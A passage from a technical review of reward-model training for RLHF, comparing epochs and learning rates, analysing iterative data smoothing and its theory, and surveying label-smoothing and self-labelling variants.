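| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 1 epoch | 60.0 |
| 6 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 2 epochs | 63.5 |
| 9 | 3 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 61.9 |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 1 epoch | 55.6 |
| 40 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 2 epochs | 52.9 |
| 60 | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 3 epochs | 49.8 |

The scores rise to a single peak and then fall, and the two runs with a product of 3 have the same average. This would be expected if the second epoch helped mainly because one epoch at a low rate was too little training. The team did not try any rate between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, so one epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶ might have matched the best result with half the training. The sweep shows that two epochs can beat one at the same learning rate, but it does not show whether they still would if each had its own best rate.

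The averages also hide large changes within domains. The next table breaks down the Qwen runs. (Some of the domain headings in the paper's sweep table appear to be swapped. The labels here follow its other results table, which lists the same two-epoch scores.)

| Domain | Prompts | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 73.3 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 32.5 |
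| Math | 183 | 70.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.0 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Staying on topic | 495 | 63.2 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| Ties | 102 | 47.5 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

In the second epoch, the model got worse in four domains and much better in the other two, so its average barely changed. Ties has only 102 prompts but counts as much in the average as any other domain. A developer who cares about factual accuracy would stop training this model after one epoch, while one who wants focused answers would train it for two.

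The team trained 120 reward models in all, including some that started from later versions of Tülu 3. There were 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and in eight of them the best reward model was trained for two epochs. If the team tried one and two epochs about equally often and the choice made no difference, we would expect nine, so this count favors neither. Still, a version of Tülu 3 that had already been through reinforcement learning, trained on both data sets at 1 × 10⁻⁶, scored 64.8 after one epoch and 68.7 after two. This is another gain from a second epoch at the lowest learning rate, where one epoch is most likely to be too little.

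### Effects on best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

The team also tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores led to better answers. For best-of-n sampling, the supervised Tülu model generated 16 answers to each question from several public tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

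With PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the relationship was much weaker. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored from about 50 to 69 on *RewardBench 2* all raised that average to between 59.5 and 60.7, as long as they came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts.

The paper concludes that training for several epochs does not inherently hurt a reward model in later use. Its results include four comparisons in which only the number of epochs changed:

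| Reward model | Epochs | Best-of-n score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu pairs, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |
| Tülu pairs, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Both data sets, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
| Skywork pairs, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |

For best-of-n sampling, a second epoch helped slightly and a third hurt. The PPO score fell in all four comparisons, but three of the declines were half a point or less. The two reward models with identical settings gave PPO scores of 59.5 and 60.3, so declines of that size could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with little or no harm.

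The PPO scores also leave out any later decline from overoptimization, because the team reported the best checkpoint from each policy's training. If training a reward model for extra epochs made policies deteriorate sooner, the published score might not change.

Another comparison suggests that repeating the data is harmful in itself. The model trained for three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ had the same product of learning rate and epochs as the two trained for one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶, and about the same benchmark score. But its best-of-n score was 51.2, against 53.6 and 53.0 for the one-epoch models. Three models are too few to confirm this.

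### Other recent recipes

Other recent papers report less about how the two settings interact. Wang and colleagues tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their Bradley–Terry model, but only with one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* found one epoch best, but its recipe doesn't specify whether the learning rate was lowered for the longer runs. If it was the same, the longer runs also had a larger summed learning rate.

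*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a reward model trained with LoRA for two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Its developers said they limited the training budget to reduce the risk of brittle reward patterns. They considered two epochs cautious, but Wang and colleagues' reason for stopping after one implies that two is too many. Neither team published a comparison.

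### Earlier results with LoRA

Two older studies found that reward models tolerated more than one epoch. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion weights, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. They used about 18,000 human comparisons of answers to questions, 100,000 pairs labeled by upvotes on technical forums, and 40,000 synthetic pairs labeled by the instructions used to generate each response. They trained until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one to two epochs. For a separate analysis, they continued to five epochs, and accuracy did not fall significantly.

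This result is weaker than it sounds. Accuracy on the human comparisons was only 61.5%, and with 1,600 validation pairs its standard error was 1.2 points, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The researchers didn't report validation loss. For most training pairs, the average margin from the second epoch to the fifth was close to zero. The models apparently hadn't learned many of the individual labels, so they had little opportunity to overfit. Verhoeven and colleagues' models, by contrast, assigned a high probability to most of their training labels.

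Yang and colleagues (2024) chose two epochs for LoRA by watching validation loss on 4,000 of their 400,000 training pairs. The loss levelled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. They used a cosine learning-rate schedule. If it covered all three epochs and fell to zero, the third epoch accounted for only 6% of the learning rate summed over all training steps, and the loss would probably have stayed flat whether or not repeating the data was harmful.

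For full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, they trained for one epoch because they considered it more prone to overfitting. With LoRA, the addition to a weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,PQ$$

Only $P$ and $Q$ change during training. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $P$ and rows in $Q$, and $\alpha$ sets the scale of the addition. With $r=32$, as in their experiments, a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million. This restricts the changes training can make, so it is reasonable to expect slower overfitting.

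Training only a small fraction of the weights still leaves enough capacity to memorize labels. Verhoeven and colleagues trained about 2% of a billion weights, which is more than 300 weights for every pair in PRISM, and validation loss was best after one epoch.

Yang and colleagues' two recipes differed in learning rate and batch size as well as in the use of LoRA. The LoRA runs used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 16 pairs per update, while full fine-tuning used 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 512 pairs. Each LoRA epoch therefore had 32 times as many updates for the same number of pairs, at five times the learning rate. Learning rates summed over updates are not directly comparable between the two methods, because LoRA multiplies its trained matrices together. To find out how much LoRA itself helps, a developer would have to tune the learning rate separately for each method and compare them after one and two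 epochs on the same pairs. Until someone publishes that comparison, the advice to use two epochs for LoRA and one for full fine-tuning is a plausible starting point with little direct evidence.

### Why the reports conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Source of labels | Measure | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | People | Validation loss | Clearly worse after several epochs |
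| Verhoeven and colleagues | People | Validation loss and accuracy | Worse after the first epoch |
| Singhal and colleagues | People, upvotes and generation instructions | Validation accuracy | No significant fall after five epochs |
| Yang and colleagues | Merged preference collections | Validation loss | Level from the second epoch |
| *RewardBench 2* | Mostly language models | Accuracy on a separate benchmark | Better at low learning rates, worse at a high one |

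Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A separate benchmark doesn't test a reward model on unseen pairs from the training source, so the model could get worse at predicting GPT-4o's verdicts on new Tülu pairs while improving on the benchmark. The InstructGPT team tracked validation loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same.

The source of the labels may matter just as much. The reports of harm from InstructGPT, Llama 2, *Nemotron-Cascade* and Verhoeven and colleagues all involved human preferences, while the clearest gains from a second epoch came with labels from GPT-4o. A single language model probably labels more consistently than a group of people. If so, fewer of its labels would conflict with the general pattern, and the reward model would have less noise to memorize in a second epoch. The human comparisons that Singhal and colleagues used are a partial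 exception. Nobody in these studies trained the same model on human and machine labels for the same responses, so the pattern could have another cause.

Differences in the amount of training explain some of the rest. A model whose weights have changed too little after one epoch will benefit from a second, regardless of the labels. But the total change in the weights can't be the whole explanation, because the InstructGPT team found that raising the learning rate by 50% made little difference, while training for several epochs clearly harmed the model.

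The effect of data size is harder to predict. One epoch on a small data set has few updates, so the model may need a second. But a small data set also has fewer examples of each general pattern, which makes the model more likely to lower the loss by memorizing. In the *RewardBench 2* sweep, the second epoch helped more on 270,000 Tülu pairs than on 80,000 Skywork pairs, but the two sets also differ in quality and subject matter.

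### A small search

A useful search varies the learning rate and the number of epochs together. If neighboring learning rates differ by a factor of two, every two-epoch run except the one at the highest rate has the same summed learning rate as the one-epoch run at twice its rate. For full fine-tuning of a model with about 8 billion weights, the grid could be centered on 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best rate in the *RewardBench 2* sweep. Each grid entry gives the learning rate times the number of epochs, in units of 10⁻⁶.

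| Peak learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 6 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 12 |

For LoRA, the learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ that Yang and colleagues used is a reasonable center for the range to try. All six runs should use the same batch size, validation pairs, and type of schedule, and each run should complete its schedule.

The grid takes nine epochs of training. Yang and colleagues needed 30.4 GPU-hours to train a 2-billion-weight model with LoRA for two epochs on 40,000 pairs, and 93.6 for a 7-billion-weight model. At those speeds, the grid would take about 137 GPU-hours for the smaller model and 421 for the larger. Running it on a small sample of the data would take less compute but would be misleading, because a quarter of the pairs gives a quarter of the updates per epoch, and the best learning rate may differ from the best one for the full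 data.

The developer should look at the one-epoch column first. If the best result there comes from the highest or lowest learning rate tested, the developer should extend the search in that direction before drawing conclusions about the number of epochs.

The developer next compares each two-epoch run at the two lower rates with the one-epoch run at twice its rate, for example two epochs at 3 × 10⁻⁶ with one epoch at 6 × 10⁻⁶. If two epochs at 6 × 10⁻⁶ give the best result, the developer needs to add a one-epoch run at 12 × 10⁻⁶ for comparison. If the two runs in a pair perform equally well, the second pass offers no advantage, and one epoch at the higher rate takes half the compute. If the two-epoch run is clearly better than every one-epoch run, the second epoch is worth the extra compute. If it is clearly worse than the one-epoch run in its pair, repeating the data is probably doing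 harm, and the half-data experiment can confirm this.

Two identically configured models in *RewardBench 2* suggest that a difference smaller than about one point may disappear with another random seed. The developer should therefore repeat the best one-epoch and two-epoch settings with a second seed, and keep the one-epoch model if the difference does not recur.

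## Iterative data smoothing

Lower learning rates and fewer epochs limit how much a reward model can memorize, while iterative data smoothing (IDS) changes the labels it trains on. After each epoch, IDS moves every label part of the way towards the reward model's own prediction, so the model trains on the original hard labels only once. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao introduced the method in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, after tracing overfitting to options that rarely appear in the data. In their experiments, loss on unseen pairs kept falling under IDS after ordinary training had begun to overfit. However, the experiments were small, and the method's theory doesn't apply to the settings used in the language-model experiments.

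### How the labels change

Each training pair starts with a hard label, 1 if the first response won and 0 if the second did. Every epoch then has two steps. The developer trains the model on the current labels, using the version of the Bradley–Terry loss that accepts soft labels. Then the model scores every training pair again, and each label $y$ moves towards the probability $p$ that the model gives to the first response winning:

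$$y_{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,y+\beta\,p$$

The setting $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The language-model experiments used 0.7, so each new label was 30% old label and 70% prediction.

At $\beta=0.7$, if a pair has a label of 1 and the model gives that label a probability of 0.7, the first update changes the label to 0.3 + 0.49 = 0.79. If the model gives it a probability of only 0.2, the new label is 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44. That is below one half, so the next epoch trains the model to slightly favor the response the labeler rejected. The first update reverses every label to which the model gives a probability below 2/7, or about 29%.

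Soft labels also put the minimum of the loss at a finite margin. The slope of the loss at margin $m$ is $\sigma(m)-y$, which is zero when the prediction $\sigma(m)$ equals the label $y$. The table follows five pairs that all began with a label of 1. Its last column gives the margin that minimizes each pair's loss in the next epoch. With hard labels, that margin would be infinite in every row.

| Margin after the first epoch | Predicted probability | New label | Margin with the lowest loss |
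|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.37 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 1.32 |
| 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| −1.39 | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| −3.00 | 0.05 | 0.33 | −0.69 |

Training on the pair at −3 still moves the model towards the labeler's choice, but only until the pair's margin reaches −0.69, where the model still scores the rejected response higher.

The original labels make up 30% of the training labels after one update, 9% after two and less than 3% after three. From then on, the model trains almost entirely on its own earlier predictions.

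Subtracting $p$ from both sides of the update rule shows what this does to training:

$$y_{\text{new}}-p=(1-\beta)(y-p)$$

The gradient from each pair is proportional to the gap between its label and the model's prediction. At $\beta=0.7$, each update cuts that gap to 30% of its previous size, for good and bad labels alike. If the predictions hardly changed afterwards, the gradients from successive epochs would have relative sizes of 1, 0.3, 0.09 and so on, so running IDS forever would amount to about 1.4 ordinary epochs. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it is only a rough guide, because predictions do change and optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients. But it suggests that IDS may help largely by slowing training down, which a developer could do more simply by lowering the learning rate after the first epoch.

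IDS also works on rankings of several responses. If the loss splits a ranking into pairs, as InstructGPT's did, the developer can smooth each pair's label separately. A loss that treats the ranking as a whole is much less convenient, because the exact version of IDS needs a soft label for every possible order, and nine responses have 362,880 possible orders.

### Frequent and rare comparisons

The researchers explain IDS with the bandit, in which a table holds a separate score for each arm. Training changes the margin between two arms quickly if the data compare them often, and slowly if they rarely do. The labels of all pairs change at the same speed, set by $\beta$, so the developer can try to choose a $\beta$ that puts this speed between the other two. Arms compared often then reach the correct margin before their labels have moved much. For arms compared only once or twice, the label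 moves first. Because the scores start out equal, the label moves towards one half and the margin stays near zero.

Theorem 3.3 makes the first half of this argument precise. Suppose that the data compare two arms $n$ times and the first arm wins a share $\mu$ of those comparisons. Let $d$ be the margin between them, $y$ their label and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The researchers replace the separate epochs with continuous time, which gives two equations that simplify to

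$$\dot d=\alpha n\big[(2\mu-1)\,y+1-\mu-\sigma(d)\big],\qquad \dot y=\beta\big[\sigma(d)-y\big]$$

where a dot means the rate of change. At the start, $d=0$ and $y=1$. If training stops at a time $T$ when $\beta T$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$ but $\alpha nT$ is large, then

$$\big|\sigma(d(T))-\mu\big|\le\max\!\Big(2(1-e^{-\varepsilon}),\;e^{-\mu(1-\mu)\alpha nT}\Big),\qquad y(T)\ge e^{-\varepsilon}$$

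For example, let the first arm win 73% of the time, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha nT=50$. The model's prediction is then within 0.02 of 0.73, and the label is still at least 0.99. For a pair compared a thousandth as often, $\alpha nT$ is 0.05 and the bound is 0.99, which says almost nothing. The margin of that pair has barely left zero. (The printed proof bounds the square of the error, not the error itself, but a slightly different argument gives the theorem as stated.)

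The theorem also states that the equations have only one stationary point, where the margin is zero and the label is one half. If that held for the algorithm, running IDS long enough would erase everything it had learned, so developers would still have to stop it in time. The researchers accept this and rely on stopping while $\beta T$ is small.

However, the equations don't match the algorithm when a pair of arms has both wins and losses. Suppose the model gives the first arm a 73% chance of winning. The algorithm moves the label of every comparison between these arms towards 0.73, whichever arm won. The equations use $y$ for the comparisons that the first arm won and $1-y$ for those it lost, so they move the labels of the losses towards 0.27. If the first arm wins 73% of the comparisons, the average label therefore moves towards 0.61 instead of 0.73. Each such shift pulls the margin closer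 to zero, which produces the forgetting.

Under the algorithm itself, training stops changing the model whenever every label equals the model's prediction, because all the slopes are then zero and the labels stay fixed too. This can happen with any reward model. IDS therefore doesn't necessarily make the model forget what it has learned, and the final model depends on how much it learned before the labels matched its predictions.

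### When each pair has only one label

Data in which annotators compare two responses at a time usually give each pair a single label, so $\mu=1$. The theorem's bound is then $e^0=1$, which any two probabilities satisfy. The claim of a single resting point fails too, even for the paper's own equations. They become

$$\dot d=\alpha n\big[y-\sigma(d)\big],\qquad \dot y=\beta\big[\sigma(d)-y\big]$$

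Multiplying the first equation by $\beta$ and the second by $\alpha n$ and adding them gives zero, so $\beta d+\alpha n\,y$ never changes. It starts at $\alpha n$. At rest, $y=\sigma(d)$, and therefore

$$d=\frac{\alpha n}{\beta}\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

This result follows directly from the paper's equations, though it doesn't appear in the paper. The ratio $\alpha n/\beta$ compares how fast the margin changes with how fast the label changes.

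| Ratio $\alpha n/\beta$ | Final margin | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 3.36 | 0.97 |

A single label therefore leaves a lasting but finite margin. If $\beta$ is too large, the model learns almost nothing from a single label, and if $\beta$ is too small, the model becomes nearly as confident as it would be after many epochs of ordinary training.

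The same steps work for pairs with mixed verdicts if the calculation follows the algorithm instead of the paper's equations. The average label then starts at $\mu$, and the margin settles at

$$d=\frac{\alpha n}{\beta}\big(\mu-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The ratio grows with the number of comparisons. If it is 0.1 for two arms compared once, it is 100 for two others compared 1,000 times. When the first arm wins 73% of those 1,000 comparisons, the margin settles at 0.95, close to the correct value of 1. For the pair compared once, the margin settles at only 0.05. This is the intended effect of IDS, and in this simple case it doesn't depend on stopping training at the right time.

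Language data lack this contrast between frequent and rare comparisons. If every pair has one label, $n$ is the same for all pairs, and no choice of $\beta$ can treat them differently. Any useful difference has to come from the features that responses share. The model predicts a label confidently when many other pairs support it, so the label stays high. If the other pairs contradict the label, the prediction is low and the label falls. The researchers offer a similar intuition about responses that the data cover well, but their theorems treat each pair of arms separately and can't show whether the intuition holds in a network.

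### Pessimism and the bandit simulations

The paper compares IDS with an older idea called pessimism, which lowers the scores of options that the data cover poorly. Its version, pessimistic maximum likelihood, first fits the scores in the ordinary way and then subtracts a penalty:

$$\hat r_{\text{PE}}(a)=\hat r(a)-\lambda_a\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of comparisons, and $\lambda_a$ comes from a matrix that records how often each pair of arms was compared. The penalty is meant to be roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ for an arm with $k$ comparisons, so it is about 1 for one comparison and 0.03 for 1,000. A policy then avoids an arm that looks good only because of one lucky win.

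In earlier work, Zhu and colleagues proved that a policy trained on such scores approaches the best possible one if the best arm appears in at least some fixed share of the comparisons and the scores stay within fixed limits. In the three-armed example, arm 3's score is infinite, so subtracting a finite penalty doesn't change it. A language model's scores have no fixed limits either, and the penalty would take a lot of computation for a large network. The researchers therefore looked for a method that would penalize rare comparisons without calculating the uncertainty of each score.

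In the bandit simulations with 60 comparisons, pessimism overfitted over repeated epochs, just as ordinary training did. Under IDS, with a learning rate of 0.01 and $\beta=0.001$, the loss fell and then levelled off. The researchers then computed the best policy for each set of scores under different limits on how far it could move from choosing arms at random. With a loose limit, the policy based on IDS reached the highest possible reward, while those based on ordinary training and pessimism showed overoptimization.

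These results all come from one random draw of the data, which shows that IDS can help but not how often it does. The researchers said they used a single draw to keep the graph clean, since the policy results depend heavily on which comparisons are in the sample. That dependence is a reason to average over many draws, which takes very little compute in a bandit.

It is also unclear whether IDS succeeded for the reason the theory gives. If each update used all 60 comparisons at once, the label of a pair compared once would move about three times as fast as its margin, as intended, and the formula above gives a final margin of about 0.15. If each comparison triggered its own update, the margin would move 20 times as fast as the label and settle at about 2.1, twice its true value. The description of the experiment gives no batch size, so either is possible. The margin is finite in both cases,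 which alone may have been enough to prevent the worst results.

The paper also describes a second version of IDS that keeps the hard labels and gives each pair a weight instead. A confidence value $c$ starts at 1 and moves towards the model's prediction just as the label does in the main version, and the loss on the pair is multiplied by $2c-1$, or by zero if that is negative. With $\beta=0.7$, a pair with a prediction of 0.7 has a weight of 0.58 after one update, while a pair with a prediction of 0.2 is removed from training. This version overfitted in preliminary experiments. A likely reason is that the remaining pairs still have hard labels, so nothing limits their margins.

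### Results with language models

For the main experiments, the researchers trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights. They took the prompts and responses from Anthropic's collection of human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, but replaced the human labels with simulated ones. A 6-billion-weight reward model, already trained on the same collection, served as the "ground truth". For each pair of responses, the researchers used this model's two scores to compute the Bradley–Terry probability that one response would be preferred to the other, then drew a label at random with that probability. The smaller models trained on these labels at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with 128 pairs per update.

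At all three model sizes, ordinary training overfitted after one to two epochs, while the test loss under IDS kept falling until it levelled off. Larger models improved more after the first epoch, and the researchers suggested that this was because larger models' predictions made better labels. The results appear almost entirely as graphs, so the exact size of the benefit is hard to state.

They then used PPO to train a policy with 125 million weights. For each method, they used the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss, so ordinary training had the benefit of early stopping. The true reward, as measured by the 6-billion-weight model, fell within a few thousand steps when the policy was trained on the ordinary reward model, but kept growing with the IDS reward model. This suggests that IDS does more than make early stopping unnecessary.

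An appendix repeats the experiments on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. Ordinary training didn't lose much test accuracy there, and IDS differed from it only slightly in loss and accuracy, yet the policies had clearly different true rewards. Wen and colleagues' experiments make such a difference plausible, but PPO results vary with the random seed, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would separate the effect of IDS from chance.

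### What the experiments leave open

The simulated labels suit IDS unusually well because they follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and their errors are random and independent. Human labels also contain mistakes that many people share, such as a preference for longer answers. A reward model learns those shared mistakes during the first epoch, and IDS then adds them to the remaining labels. Even when the user was right, IDS would weaken or reverse many of the labels that Verhoeven and colleagues' models had to memorize, such as those favoring a one-word answer or a refusal.

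*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) suggests that the human labels in Anthropic's collection may be noisier than those in other data sets, because models trained on them made less certain predictions. Zhu and colleagues replaced those labels with simulated ones, which removed the noise that makes the collection hard to learn from. Simulated labels are common in research on overoptimization because they let researchers measure a policy's true reward. Gao and colleagues used them, as did *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Simulated labels are less suitable for a method that decides which human labels to overrule.

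*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* also found that its reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of the training labels were reversed. If random errors do so little damage to rankings, correcting them may improve accuracy only slightly. The main benefit of IDS would then be smaller margins on doubtful pairs, which would lower validation loss and could make policy training less likely to favor responses with inflated scores. This explanation would fit the results on Reddit summaries.

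The value of $\beta$ is another problem, because Theorem 3.3 requires $\beta T$ to be small, and at $\beta=0.7$ it reaches 0.7 after a single epoch. The first term of the bound is then $2(1-e^{-0.7})$, or 1.007, which exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the language-model experiments. The researchers used the same $\beta$ in all of them and published no comparison with other values.

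InstructGPT's figures show why so much weight on the model's prediction is risky. If all pairs are equally hard, one labeler picks the majority's response about 84% of the time, while the reward models matched 72.4% of unseen labels from the labelers they had learned from. If the models' errors are independent of the labelers', then the share $x$ of pairs on which a model picks the majority's response satisfies

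$$0.84\,x+0.16\,(1-x)=0.724$$

which gives $x\approx0.83$. By this rough estimate, the model and a single labeler are about equally reliable. Combining their verdicts makes sense, but it isn't obvious that the model should get more than twice the labeler's weight.

Under IDS, the researchers also restored the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, because bad labels in one epoch could harm the model. They chose it by loss on a validation set separate from the test set used for the graphs, so the comparison didn't leak test data. But restoring checkpoints is a form of early stopping. An epoch that makes the model worse has no lasting effect, and the labels are never updated with predictions from a bad checkpoint. The paper doesn't specify whether ordinary training also restored the best checkpoint after each epoch. If it didn't, part of the difference between the loss curves comes from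 restoring checkpoints, not from the labels.

The language-model experiments omit several simpler methods. They don't test pessimism, which appears only in the bandit experiments, or fixed label smoothing, which moves every label the same distance from 0 or 1. *GRAM* (2025) later described fixed label smoothing as critical for training its own generative reward models. The experiments also have no run that creates soft labels once, after the first epoch, and then keeps them fixed, which would show whether the labels need to change repeatedly. A run with a lower learning rate in later epochs, also missing, would show whether IDS does more than slow training down.

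A developer can fill some of these gaps with five runs on the same pairs:

| Run | Labels in the second epoch | Learning rate in the second epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One epoch | None | None |
| Two epochs | Hard | Unchanged |
| Two epochs, slower | Hard | 30% of the first |
| Two epochs, smoothed | Fixed, for example 0.9 and 0.1 | Unchanged |
| IDS | Updated with $\beta=0.7$ | Unchanged |

All the runs should use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and the validation pairs must keep their original labels so that the model isn't evaluated partly against its own predictions. The one-epoch run should complete its own learning-rate schedule, and the IDS run is worth repeating with a smaller $\beta$, such as 0.3. If IDS only matches the run with the lower learning rate, the developer can use that rate and keep the original training labels.

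Rescoring all the training pairs takes about a third as much computation as an epoch of training. The developer could avoid most of this computation by saving the model's prediction for each pair just before training on it. In the first epoch, these predictions would also be better labels in one respect, because the model hasn't yet learned anything from the pair's original label. Predictions made at the end of the epoch partly repeat that label, since one exposure can be enough to memorize it. However, the saved predictions for the first few hundred pairs would be close to random, so the developer would still need to rescore those pairs.

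### The same idea in image classification

Training on a moving average of labels and predictions is older than IDS. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) uses nearly the same update for image classifiers. The classifier trains on the original labels for the first 60 of 200 epochs. After that, each time an image comes up, its label moves 10% of the way towards the current prediction. Images with uncertain labels also count for less in the loss.

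Huang and colleagues tested some of the simpler methods that the IDS paper left out. They corrupted 40% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Their method classified 92.6% of test images correctly, compared with 81.8% for early stopping and 71.6% for label smoothing. Its updated labels matched the true category for 94.6% of the training images. Without the moving average, accuracy fell to 72.0%. These results show that using a model's predictions to correct random label errors can work much better than early stopping.

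They also varied the speed of the update. In the notation of IDS, accuracy changed as follows:

| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 84.4% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 91.9% | 90.2% |

The best values were far below 0.7. Starting too early also hurt accuracy, which was 89.6% when the updates began after 20 epochs instead of 60. Huang and colleagues explain that early predictions are inaccurate and can make the labels unstable. IDS starts updating labels after one epoch and changes them much faster. A reward model starts from a trained language model and trains for only a few epochs, so it may need faster updates, but the image results are a good reason to test smaller values of $\beta$.

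Preference data are also harder to correct than image labels. With ten categories, a classifier can detect that a picture of a ship is mislabeled as a frog, because thousands of other pictures show what ships look like. The corrupted image labels were random and each picture had a correct label, whereas a preference between two good answers may not have one. The reward model also often has little evidence about which answer is better besides the label it would change.

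### Adoption and later variants

*Iterative Data Smoothing* appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. No independent replication of its language-model results seems to have been published. Developers more often cite the paper for its account of overfitting, as *RLBFF* does, than use its remedy, IDS. *RewardBench 2* cites the paper but does not include an IDS run in its comparison of training lengths. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their reward models with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, not IDS.

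Soft labels themselves have spread further. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a reward model trained on them in two stages. The developers found that reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data, so they used each dataset once. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality samples that a group of other reward models had relabeled. The second used about 350,000 better samples. Some of their labels came from the strength of people's preferences and some from groups of models. The most trusted pairs had a label of 0.999, and trusted ties had 0.5.

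This design avoids one weakness of IDS because no model grades its own training data. Several models are less likely to make the same accidental errors, though they can still share biases. When the models disagreed with the human verdict on a high-quality sample, the developers moved that sample to the first stage, so doubtful pairs came early in training. The report doesn't specify whether the collapse happened with hard or soft labels. If it happened with soft labels, softening the labels isn't enough to make a second epoch safe.

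Later methods that repeatedly revise their training labels differ mainly in how much influence they leave to the human labels. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) describes a model that judges how well products match a search in an online shop. In each round, the previous checkpoint produces soft labels for the training data, and the new loss combines them with the human labels using a fixed weighting. The human labels therefore keep their influence in every round, whereas in IDS it falls below 3% after three updates. A developer who worries about entrenching a reward model's mistakes could include the human labels in its loss in the same way.

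*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) trained a reward model for text and images and used the model's scores to clean other preference data. Among the pairs whose labels the scores contradicted, it flipped the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. It then kept only the pairs that the trained model ranked in line with their labels, retrained on the result and cleaned the data again. IDS leaves a contradicted pair with a label near one half, which later predictions can still change. *DT2IT-MRM* instead flips the label or drops the pair, so the next round of training loses any useful exceptions to the model's predictions.

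*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) addresses a shortage of labels rather than overfitting. It starts with a small set of human comparisons and improves the reward model over several rounds by training it on its own judgments. The final models improved on the starting models by an average of 7.88% and sometimes matched or beat those trained on all the human labels. This suggests that a model's own judgments can be useful training data, but it doesn't show that they should replace human labels a developer already has.

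*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its judgments. It averages the verdicts from earlier rounds, then combines that average with the current verdict to make the next training label. A plain average of ten earlier verdicts gives each a weight of 10%. IDS at $\beta=0.7$ gives the latest prediction 70% and the one before it 21%, so one bad epoch can change most of a label. Zhu and colleagues restored their best checkpoint because of this risk. Averaging over more rounds or choosing a smaller $\beta$ would reduce the risk.

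## Other ways to train longer or to gain more from one pass

IDS uses the reward model to revise its own training labels. Simpler methods soften every label by a fixed amount or correct only the labels that look wrong. Other methods use the compute of a second epoch to train on new pairs, or to train a larger model or several models. Researchers have rarely compared these methods with a plain two-epoch run, so most of the evidence is indirect.

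### Fixed label smoothing

Label smoothing lowers the target for every chosen response from 1 to a fixed value such as 0.9. With a smoothing parameter $\alpha$, the loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\log\sigma(-m)$$

As with the soft labels in IDS, the loss is lowest when the model's prediction equals the target, which happens at the margin

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

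For a target of 0.9, this margin is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. It is 2.9 for a target of 0.95 and 1.4 for 0.8. Beyond the margin for a given target, the loss rises again, so training pulls the two scores closer together. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes its own margin upwards under each kind of label.

| Margin | Push with a label of 1 | Push with a label of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.853 |
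| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 |

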